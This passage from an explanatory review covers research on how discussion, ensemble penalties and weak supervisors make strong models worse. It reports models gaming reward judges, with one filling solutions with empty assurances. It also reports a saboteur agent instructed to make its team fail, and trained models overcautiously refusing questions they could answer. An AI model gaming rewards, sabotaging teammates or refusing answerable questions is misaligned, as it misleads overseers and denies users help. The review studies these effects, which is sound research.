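The researchers used another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, to count such moves. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with it 94 per cent of the time. Teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further short of their expert (a correlation of 0.55 on the Moon exercise and 0.69 on the election). Teams whose experts gave more ground also did worse (0.58 and 0.61), while those whose non-experts deferred more did better. The yacht exercise showed the same tendencies, but they were too weak to rule out chance. These are correlations, so compromise may partly be a sign of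 a difficult discussion rather than the cause of a bad result.

Larger teams fell further behind. The researchers compared teams of two, four and eight, and the correlation between size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 across the exercises. However, each team had only one expert, whose share of the votes fell from a half to an eighth as teams grew, so the expert would have lost influence even if nobody had compromised.

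Whether this is levelling down depends on how the other agents fared. Teams matched or beat the average of their members' individual results, so the non-experts did gain from the expert's information. But they could have gained more by copying the expert's ranking, without making the expert's result worse. The expert's loss was therefore avoidable, as in the cancer-screening example, where one group's gain did not depend on the other group's loss.

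### What to compare a team with

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five standard tests. Different models were best on different questions. The researchers report that teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of the score they would have got by always picking an agent with the right answer, if there was one. That baseline is very demanding, because nobody could do this without the answer key. The table also gives a more practical baseline, the score of the best single model on each test.

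| Test | Vote without discussion | Best single model | Team not told | Team told | Best agent on every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 44.0% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

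Teams that did not know which member was the expert scored between 0.5 and 2 points below the best single model on four of the tests. With 100 questions per test, differences of that size could easily be chance. On MATH-500, the team scored 10.5 points below the best single model. The team's best member, GPT-4o-mini, scored 73.5 per cent alone, and two of the others scored below 40 per cent.

That loss seems to have come from giving the weaker models equal votes, not from discussion. A vote without discussion scored 61.0 per cent on MATH-500. Discussion scored 2 points higher, and it also beat voting on the other four tests. In contrast, Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups usually did worse after debate than before it. The results may differ because their models were older and smaller.

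Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five tests, by 1.5 to 8 points. But the comparison favours the teams, because the researchers used the correct answers to name a separate expert for each question. A team that always copied the named expert would have reached the score in the last column, and the actual teams fell short of it by 2.3 to 11.5 points, or 3.7 to 24.2 per cent. The paper's summary gives a range of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent for teams "told who the expert is", but in its table that range comes from the teams that were not told.

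The table also weakens the paper's conclusion that teams find it harder to use expertise than to identify it. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert raised the team's score by more than the shortfall that remained. On SimpleQA, for example, it added 9 points and left a shortfall of 2.3. The conclusion fits the ranking exercises much better.

### Compromise as protection against a saboteur

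The habit of compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking for the Moon or yacht exercise and told it to make the team do badly. The other agents had no special information. The team's results hardly changed, whatever its size or mixture of models. The researchers suggest that discussion dilutes a saboteur's influence for the same reason it dilutes an expert's.

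They ran each condition only three times, and an agent arguing for the worst possible ranking should be fairly easy to resist. A cleverer saboteur would argue for a plausible mistake. Hao and colleagues tested how GPT-4o responds to such an agent, using questions on which the model had seemed easy to mislead. When the other agent merely stated a wrong answer, GPT-4o adopted it 64 per cent of the time. When the agent added a plausible argument written for that question, the figure rose to 87 per cent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it rose from 20 to 37 per cent.

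### Training models on the outcome of a debate

In the examples so far, agreement has come only from instructions and votes. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained models to agree in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Three copies of a small model answered a question, read each other's reasoning and answered again. The researchers then trained the model to favour the majority's responses over the minority's, without using any correct answers. This extends an approach in which a single model is rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own samples.

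Training raised the share of GSM8K problems on which all three copies of Qwen 2B, the smallest of the four models, agreed from 13.4 to 43.4 per cent. The share on which all three copies disagreed fell from 45.6 to 19.8 per cent.

Accuracy rose too, but by much less, and the gain depended on the training method. Before training, the vote after a debate was right 49.6 per cent of the time. Training the model to imitate the majority's responses raised this to 50.5 per cent, and rewarding it for matching the majority's answer raised it to 54.1. Two methods that contrast the majority's reasoning with the minority's reached 58.5 and 63.1 per cent. The model's accuracy when working alone also rose, from 23.0 per cent to as much as 45.1, so at least some of the extra agreement came from better answers.

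Some of the gain came from the models learning to finish their answers within the length limit. Samanta and colleagues limited each response to 256 tokens, and at first 13.8 per cent of responses contained no answer that a program could read. After training, that fell to 0.6 per cent. They report that the trained models kept their advantage when there was no length limit, so this doesn't explain the whole gain.

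Imitating the majority lowered Llama 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.0 to 66.3 per cent after a debate, and from 57.9 to 42.1 per cent when it answered alone. Contrasting the majority's reasoning with the minority's instead raised the two figures to 81.9 and 77.4 per cent. Debate accounted for only part of the gain. When the researchers used a similar contrast but took the vote before any debate, Llama 8B's accuracy when answering alone still rose by 12.9 points, compared with 18.2 in the matching test with debate.

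Rewarding the majority's answer worked about as well as rewarding the correct one. When rewarded for matching the majority, Llama 8B scored 84.2 per cent on GSM8K and 44.8 per cent on a harder set of mathematics problems. When rewarded for correct answers, it scored 83.2 and 48.6 per cent. The debaters were copies of one model, so there was no stronger model to make worse. But as with votes within one model, training could still reinforce a wrong majority on some problems, and average accuracy does not show how often that happened.

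### Letting the better answer stand

If a team knows who its expert is, the obvious fix is to tell the others to defer. Pappu and colleagues used an automatic method to search for the most effective instructions. For the Moon exercise, the method produced instructions to treat copying the expert's ranking exactly as the safest strategy and to require very strong evidence for any change. This reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The instructions therefore avoided most of the loss, but they left the discussion with little purpose.

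Deference also helps only if the right agent is named as the expert. A team that copies its expert will copy a saboteur just as closely if somebody names the saboteur instead. Developers rarely have an answer key showing which agent is right on each question, so they would have to name the model that does best overall. If the others only copied that model, the team would do no better than the model alone. Pappu and colleagues advise developers to compare any team with its best single member before using the team.

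Another repair, which does not require knowing who the expert is, lets agents opt out of speaking in any round if they have nothing to add. When a team had not been told who its expert was, this raised its MATH-500 score from 63 to 71 per cent, which removed most of the loss compared with GPT-4o-mini alone. On the other four tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 3, which chance could explain. When the team did know who the expert was, opting out lowered its score on four of the five tests.

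General instructions to resist the group have worked less well. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff only for right answers and should try to maximise it. With this instruction, agents abandoned no fewer right answers, and in many cases they abandoned more.

Hao and colleagues gave agents an instruction encouraging independence only in the fifth of cases where they seemed most likely to adopt another agent's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points, but useful ones fell by 2.1 points, and accuracy did not clearly change. When the researchers used the answer key to pick agents that were already right and at high risk of giving way, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy in that group by 14.6 points. Protecting an agent's first answer helps if the answer is right, but an ordinary debate has no answer key to identify those cases.

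A rule that lets agents change their minds but asks them to justify it could avoid this difficulty. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, tested such a rule on medical questions with three copies of a model. Each agent had to support every claim with a named medical fact, such as a drug's target, and say whether it agreed with particular claims by the others. It could change its answer only if another agent offered a more convincing fact or it found a factual error in its own reasoning.

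They tried this because agents can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. For example, three agents all recommended atropine for a slow heartbeat, but each gave a different account of how the drug works. Ordinary debate concealed such differences. In ordinary debate on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, the share of reasoning steps that contradicted another agent's fell from 10.4 to 3.5 per cent, but the agents' reasoning also became slightly less similar. With the new rule, the similarity score rose from 0.84 to 0.91 during the debate.

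Wang and Yang calculated these scores only for agents that had chosen the same answer, and ordinary debate left more questions on which no two agents agreed. When they assumed the worst about those questions, the fall in contradictions disappeared, although ordinary debate still produced less aligned reasoning than no debate. The similarity score also measures agreement, so three agents that cite the same mistaken fact would score well on it, as would a strong agent that had adopted a weaker one's reasoning along with its answer.

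## Ensembles penalised for disagreement

The members of an ensemble usually don't see each other's answers, so they can't reach a compromise through discussion as debating agents can. A penalty on disagreement can still make their answers more similar if it applies during their training. Developers also keep the members fixed and use such a penalty to train another model, the *policy*, to produce answers that the members score highly and similarly. This can make the policy's answers worse even though the members don't change.

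### What agreement does to an average

Suppose several models each predict a number. Call one member's prediction f, the average of all the predictions f̄ and the truth y. The ensemble's prediction is f̄. A member's error has two parts:

f − y = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(f − f̄)(f̄ − y). Averaged over the members, the cross terms cancel, because the members' distances from their own average add up to zero. That leaves

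average member error = diversity + ensemble error

where errors are squared and diversity is the members' average squared distance from f̄. Equivalently, the ensemble's error is the average member's error minus diversity. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, credit this result, the *ambiguity decomposition*, to Krogh and Vedelsby. They also extend it to the losses that classifiers use.

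The table applies it to two members when the truth is 0.

| Predictions | Members' errors | Average error | Diversity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 1 and 25 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 and 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 9 and 25 | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| −5 and 5 | 25 and 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Suppose the target is 0, error is squared, and the members start at 1 and 5. A penalty on diversity pulls them towards their average with equal force, so by itself it would bring both to 3. The ensemble would still predict 3 and be no more accurate, even though the average member's error would fall from 13 to 9. The worse member would gain, but the better member's error would rise from 1 to 9. This is a transfer between members, but the better member's loss is avoidable. Moving only the worse member, from 5 to 1, would produce the same agreement and cut the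 ensemble's error from 9 to 1.

The penalty levels down if the worse member is stuck at a distance of 5 from the truth. Suppose the better member can get as close as 1, and training minimises the average squared error plus λ times diversity. Once λ exceeds 0.5, the better member starts to move away from the truth, and at λ = 3 it settles at a distance of 3. The ensemble's squared error is then 16 instead of 9. If both members could reach the truth, the penalty would do no harm, because they would agree there.

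Training an ensemble's members separately minimises their average error, which equals the ensemble's error plus the members' diversity, or disagreement. Separate training therefore already penalises disagreement with a weight of 1, compared with training the ensemble's average directly. An explicit penalty raises that weight, and a reward for diversity lowers it.

### Artificial diversity

At a weight of zero, only the ensemble's own error remains, and minimising it directly is known as joint training. Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training works worse than training each member separately, even though the ensemble's error is the one that matters in use. They compared the two on ImageNet with eight network designs, and separate training was more accurate every time, by 4 to 14 percentage points. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks, for example, was 68.10 per cent accurate after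 separate training and 62.74 per cent after joint training.

In the last row of the table, the members predict −5 and 5 and make a perfect ensemble, although each is as bad as the worse member was at the start. Joint training does not discourage this, because it rewards diversity as much as it penalises the members' errors. The researchers call it *learner collusion* when members shift their predictions in opposite directions, so that they look diverse while their average stays the same.

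They looked for signs of this in four regression datasets, moving gradually from separate to joint training. Diversity rose sharply close to fully joint training, often to well above the ensemble's error. Removing each member's constant offset from the ensemble, which cannot change the ensemble's predictions, typically eliminated about half of the diversity. Dropping some members at random also did much more damage than it did after separate training, as expected if the members' errors had been cancelling out.

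Errors that cancel on the training data may not cancel on new data. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training produced a larger gap between training and test loss. Rewarding diversity even more strongly would remove the lower limit on the loss, since moving members further apart would keep reducing it.

Diversity is therefore a poor target, whether the aim is to increase or reduce it. Training can increase it by adding errors that cancel out, or reduce it by making a good member more like a bad one.

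### Pushing networks together

Jeffares and colleagues tested rewards for diversity but not penalties. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested both in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, mostly with four members each, using four measures of disagreement and a range of weights. The table compares these ensembles' accuracy with that of ordinary ensembles.

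| Networks | Disagreement penalised | Disagreement rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Worse in 56% of 82 ensembles, better in 4% | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles |
| Large | Similar or better in 74% of 149 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134 ensembles |

Penalising disagreement often harmed ensembles of small networks, and their members also became less accurate on average. For ensembles of large networks, which are more common in practice, the penalty was usually harmless and sometimes helped. This is evidence against the idea that penalising disagreement generally makes an ensemble worse, although about a quarter of the large-network ensembles lost accuracy.

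Abe and colleagues explain that rewarding disagreement harms large networks because these networks are confident and correct about most pictures. The members of an ensemble can disagree about such a picture only if at least one becomes less confident or wrong. Small networks make more mistakes, so diversity has more to correct. The researchers are less sure why penalising disagreement is harmless. They suggest that the penalty reduces random variation between networks, much as making the networks larger does, but they have not tested this.

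The members of each ensemble had the same design and training data, so they were probably about equally good. The results therefore provide little evidence about ensembles that mix one strong member with weaker ones, the case in which the arithmetic predicts levelling down. The researchers also averaged accuracy over the members, which would hide a drop in the best member's accuracy.

On ImageNet, a mild penalty lowered the accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks only slightly, from 71.49 to 71.37 per cent. Accuracy fell to 70.16 per cent when training was nine-tenths of the way to fully joint. This drop is much smaller than the 5 points lost with fully joint training in the other study, which fits the finding that collusion appears mainly at the fully joint extreme.

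### Scoring a policy with several reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores the policy's new answers. If training pushes the policy too far towards high scores, the policy starts to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called overoptimisation.

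Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent this with five reward models, trained on the same data from different random starting points. They rewarded the policy with the mean score, the lowest score, or a score that penalised disagreement:

reward = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

The table gives invented scores for four answers, with λ = 0.5.

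| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Variance | Penalised score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Bad, but one model overrates it | 4, 4, 4, 4, 14 | 6 | 16 | −2 | 4 |
| Bad, but all five overrate it | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Good, but only two notice | 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The penalty is meant for cases like the second answer, which the mean ranks above the ordinary one because of a single faulty score. Either applying the penalty or ranking by the lowest score corrects this.

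Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judges to measure the real quality of answers. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. In one test they generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With mislabelled data, choosing by the ensemble's mean score eventually led to worse answers, while choosing by the penalised or lowest score did not.

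In reinforcement learning, both conservative scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, this penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality fell. The policy trained on the mean also drifted towards answers on which the reward models disagreed. With mislabelled data, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold with the mean and by 20 per cent with the variance penalty.

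*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences and found less benefit from the penalty. It also used five reward models, and it compared several ways of combining them, including the mean minus the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The differences were generally small, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Most of the gain came from having several reward models rather than from penalising their disagreement.

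### Errors that all the judges share

Neither conservative score helps with the third answer in the table, which all five models overrate. Eisenstein and colleagues found several real examples of this shared error. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers people preferred in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. In another task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

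They ran these tests with the mean rather than a penalty. But policies trained on the individual reward models mostly changed in the same ways, so a penalty would have had little disagreement to act on. The researchers suggest that reward models trained on the same comparisons make similar mistakes about answers unlike any in their training data, the kind a heavily trained policy tends to produce.

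Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why disagreement cannot reveal such errors. In a simple version of their model, each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. With J judges,

variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u) ÷ J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) ÷ J

The shared part does not appear in the second formula. If both variances are 1, five judges have an ensemble error variance of 1.2 and a disagreement of 0.8. If the shared variance rises to 9, the ensemble's error variance rises to 9.2, but disagreement stays at 0.8.

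Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. When the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, as in the first of these cases, five judges are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 2.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can never identify the shared error. If every judge adds three points for a confident tone, the scores are the same as they would be if a confident tone really were worth three points. Telling the two cases apart requires an outside measure of quality.

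Choosing among more answers increases the danger, because the highest score is more likely to belong to an answer that the judges overrate. Under the paper's assumptions, the upper limit on the expected overestimate grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises this limit by a factor of 1.7.

A panel of different language models can fail in the same way. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the model evaluated its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, close to what training with correct answers achieved. But when training continued far beyond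 that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had started filling its solutions with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model again learned styles of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded even when the answers were wrong.

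This panel had no explicit penalty for disagreement, so the experiment does not rule out that one would have helped. However, the collapse happened even though the reward averaged logarithms, which is already a fairly cautious rule because it gives a single low probability a lot of influence. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and one gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.29, whereas the ordinary average is 0.68.

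### Good answers that divide the judges

Every reward model scores the last answer in the table at least as highly as the ordinary answer, and two score it much higher, yet the penalised score ranks it lower. Raising one model's score increases the variance as well as the mean. Once a score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, raising it further lowers the penalised score. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance would still rank the last answer below the ordinary one, with a score of about 4.6. A policy trained on either penalised score would learn to prefer the ordinary answer.

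It is unclear how often this happens in practice. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained policies to write summaries and answer questions, subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the reward. Based on scores from a separate reward model, the penalty eliminated overoptimisation in summaries and improved results on both tasks, though the policy's score from its own reward models fell. The researchers suggest that the penalty may discourage unusual answers whether they are good or bad, and they list excessive caution about good answers as a limitation. They did not measure how many good answers the policy lost, and the average improvement shows only that any such losses were smaller than the gains.

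In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme case. They trained Gemma 2B on mathematics problems with eight judges, of which six, three or only one had the right answer. Each judge gave 1 point to a solution that matched its own answer and 0 to any other. The researchers compared ordinary training, two cautious rewards (the lowest score, and the mean minus the standard deviation) and their own method, ROSA, which samples several solutions and rewards the best one according to each judge. ROSA was the most robust to wrong judges.

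Some arithmetic suggests why the cautious rewards would work poorly. Suppose three of the eight judges are right and the others have different answers. A correct solution has a mean score of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so the mean minus the standard deviation is −0.11, which is lower than the 0 for a solution that no judge accepts. With 0/1 scores, this reward is positive only when more than half of the judges accept a solution. If the reward is instead the lowest score, it is 0 unless all the judges accept, so a correct solution would get no reward even with six judges right. ROSA differs from the cautious methods in more than the penalty, so its advantage does not measure how much the penalty hurts performance.

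Clearer evidence that strict judges can suppress good answers comes from a cut-off rather than a disagreement penalty. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". The models never learned to hold back when the judge accepted too many wrong answers, so the researchers raised the score an answer needed for acceptance. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98 per cent likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96 per cent likely.

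In the 750 training questions, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the capital of a former state just twelve times, and this judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, on questions it had not trained on, Llama refused to name 98 per cent of the former states' capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer to 94 per cent of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten most of them.

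A majority vote of five judges hardly helped, because the judges doubted the same answers. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers, and the trained models refused 85 and 95 per cent of the questions about former capitals that they had answered correctly before training. Overall accuracy and the refusal rate did not reveal the loss, because the models refused fewer questions of other kinds.

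### Protecting the members and checking the judges

The simplest way to protect an ensemble's members is to train them separately and then combine them. Agreement can then come from better members instead of a penalty for disagreement. When Abe and colleagues compared more than 1,000 ensembles built from separately trained networks, the best consisted of strong networks that made very similar predictions. Mixing different designs of similar quality helped a little, but much less than using stronger networks.

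For reward models, differences that arise before fine-tuning on human preferences are more useful. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles built from a single initial training run on general text with ensembles whose members each had their own run. The table shows how often the summary the reward models picked beat one from the original policy, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward models | Share of comparisons won |
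|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same initial training | 87.3% |
| Five with different initial training | 90% |

In reinforcement learning, the larger evaluator detected overoptimisation in the ensembles with different initial training only when they used the smallest reward models. A separate language model that had not seen the preference data found more overoptimisation, so the larger evaluator probably shared some of the reward models' errors.

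Repeating the initial training takes a lot of computation. Zhai and colleagues instead trained five small sets of added parameters on one shared model and rewarded them for differing from one another. This raised the ensemble's accuracy at predicting human preferences from 71 to 72 per cent. Disagreement within the ensemble also became a better sign that the policy had been over-optimised. But different parameters or developers do not guarantee different mistakes. Yue and Vance used judges from several laboratories. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76 to 88 per cent of cases.

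A developer can still score answers cautiously without pushing the judges to agree, by keeping them fixed while the policy trains. If the penalty could also change the judges, training could reduce it by giving them the same mistakes. The choice of score also matters, because the mean minus the variance can fall when one judge's score rises. The lowest score and the median can't, so neither would rank the good answer in the table below the ordinary one. They wouldn't rank it higher either, because only two of the five judges gave it a higher score. Coste and colleagues warn that the lowest score can be too cautious, and Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse overall than the alternatives.

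Catching errors that all the judges share requires a check from outside the panel. Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the training problems. With answers to 10 per cent of them, accuracy stayed stable during long training, and with 1 per cent it fell slightly instead of collapsing. These were mathematics problems, whose correct answers are easy to state. In other subjects the outside check may itself be a fallible judge. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in such a check look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel, so they recommend two checks with unrelated errors, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate language model.

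## Strong models trained to agree with weaker supervisors

The person who checks an AI system's work may know less about the subject than the system does. If developers train the system on that person's judgements, a weaker *supervisor* is labelling the training data for a more capable model, called the *student*. The supervisor can also be a smaller model. A student that agreed perfectly with its supervisor would copy all of the supervisor's mistakes.

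One-sided methods for image classifiers and misleading prompts keep the better side fixed and move the worse one. Here it is the other way round: the supervisor's labels stay the same throughout training, so only the student can move. If the student loses accuracy, that is levelling down, because the loss does nothing for the supervisor. (Stronger agents in a debate also give way to weaker ones, but only for the length of a conversation.)

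### Small models as teachers of GPT-4

In 2023, a team at OpenAI tested how much of a strong model's ability survives this kind of training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise future models more capable than themselves, and used small models to stand in for the people. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. The experiment had three steps:

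1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on those weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

The researchers' measure of success was

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the student 70 and the ceiling model 90, the student has recovered a third of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor's answers would also get 60 right and recover none of the gap.

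Students almost always beat their supervisors, a result the researchers called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 per cent when student and supervisor were closer in size. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, recovery was usually about 10 per cent.

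Burns and colleagues also measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can happen only if the student copies some mistakes. Suppose the student in the example above keeps 57 of the supervisor's 60 right answers and corrects 13 of its 40 wrong ones. If these are yes-or-no questions, the two agree on 84 answers, including 27 that are wrong. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

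The gap recovered cannot show levelling down, because it does not include the student's own earlier performance. Burns and colleagues did measure this for chess puzzles. Their models had seen chess games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles without further training. After training with much weaker supervisors, some students solved fewer puzzles than they had before.

On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after training on a full set of correct labels. They usually did worse when trained on weak labels, so a few correct examples could be more useful than a full dataset of weak labels.

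### Letting the student keep its own answer

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own answers. For a yes-or-no question, the student's target becomes

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 if its probability of "yes" is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

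Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the student gives it 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.2. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so the student keeps its answer and becomes more confident. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *weak to strong generalization*, describes this as encouraging the student to disagree confidently with the supervisor if necessary.

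The formula doesn't account for whether the student has good reason to be confident. A student at 0.51 gets the same target as one at 0.99, so training can turn a slight leaning towards the wrong answer into a confident mistake. The threshold also moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits only tasks with as many "yes" answers as "no" answers.

The confidence loss raised median recovery on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. With smaller students, whose own answers were less reliable, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

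The benefit also depends on how easily the student can predict the supervisor's mistakes. In one test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, much like the misleading cues in sycophancy research. Average recovery was then 0.2 per cent with ordinary training and 4.6 per cent with the confidence loss, compared with about 20 and 80 per cent without the answer in the prompt. In another test, they kept the labels' accuracy the same but made the mistakes random. Students then did much better than their labels, because there was no pattern of mistakes to learn.

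The researchers expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, so copying a human supervisor may be easier for them than copying a small model was for GPT-4. The 2023 results may therefore be too optimistic.

### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, a student must do better than its supervisor. Their theorem covers tasks where the answer is a number and error is the average squared difference. It says that

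student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

where disagreement, which they call misfit, is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the disagreement is zero, the student has copied the supervisor exactly and its error is also 0.30.

The theorem requires three conditions. The student must be able to represent the truth exactly. The set of functions it can learn must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Finally, the student must get as close to the supervisor as any function in that set can.

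The proof treats each function as a point, with squared distance standing for average squared difference. Call the truth t, the supervisor w and the trained student s. Because the set is convex, the student could move a small fraction h of the way from s towards t and still be inside it. That cannot bring it closer to w, since s is already the closest point. Therefore

|s + h(t − s) − w|² ≥ |s − w|²

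Expanding the left side, cancelling |s − w|² and dividing by h leaves

2(t − s)·(s − w) + h|t − s|² ≥ 0

As h shrinks to zero, so does the last term, which means that (t − s)·(s − w) cannot be negative. In the triangle joining the three points, the angle at s is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, or its extension to wider angles,

|t − w|² ≥ |t − s|² + |s − w|²

which is the result.

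Suppose the student can learn any point on a horizontal line, and the truth is at 0 on that line. The supervisor's error of 0.30 consists of 0.20 along the line and 0.10 at right angles to it. The student closest to the supervisor is directly below it, so it keeps the 0.20 of error along the line and loses the 0.10 that it could not represent.

### Why more disagreement can be worse

The theorem covers only the disagreement that remains once the student matches its supervisor as closely as it can. It guarantees nothing about a student that moves further from the supervisor. The table compares three students on the same line.

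| Student | Disagreement with supervisor | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the supervisor | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Moves from there to the truth | 0.30 | 0 |
| Moves equally far in the other direction | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The last two students disagree with the supervisor by the same amount, but one is perfect and the other is much worse than the supervisor. The confidence loss is designed to push a student away from the closest point, so the theorem can't show that the loss will help.

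Disagreement can also mean that the student cannot learn the right answer. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles so that a good model taught a poor one, disagreement measured the accuracy lost rather than the accuracy gained. The same happened when they gave both networks little pretraining data, because the smaller network then learned the better representation. A larger model is therefore not always the stronger one in the theorem's sense.

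A second version of the theorem allows the truth to lie slightly outside what the student can represent, but the guarantee weakens quickly. In the proof, a squared distance of only 0.01 adds at least 0.13 to the limit on the student's error when the supervisor's error is 0.30. That cancels the guaranteed gain of 0.10. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for students that can learn any weighted sum of a fixed set of features:

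gain = supervisor's error outside the student's reach − truth's squared distance from that reach

In this example the gain would still be 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, so the proof's limit can be far too pessimistic.

### Tests and extensions

In simulations, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the disagreement. They also used eight weak models to supervise a stronger one on three sets of molecular data. The simple inequality failed in all 24 cases, because the student's average error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. On one dataset, the subtraction gave a limit of −0.89, although a squared error can't be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39. The subtraction was still useful for choosing a supervisor, since the supervisor with the lowest result produced the best student on two of the three datasets.

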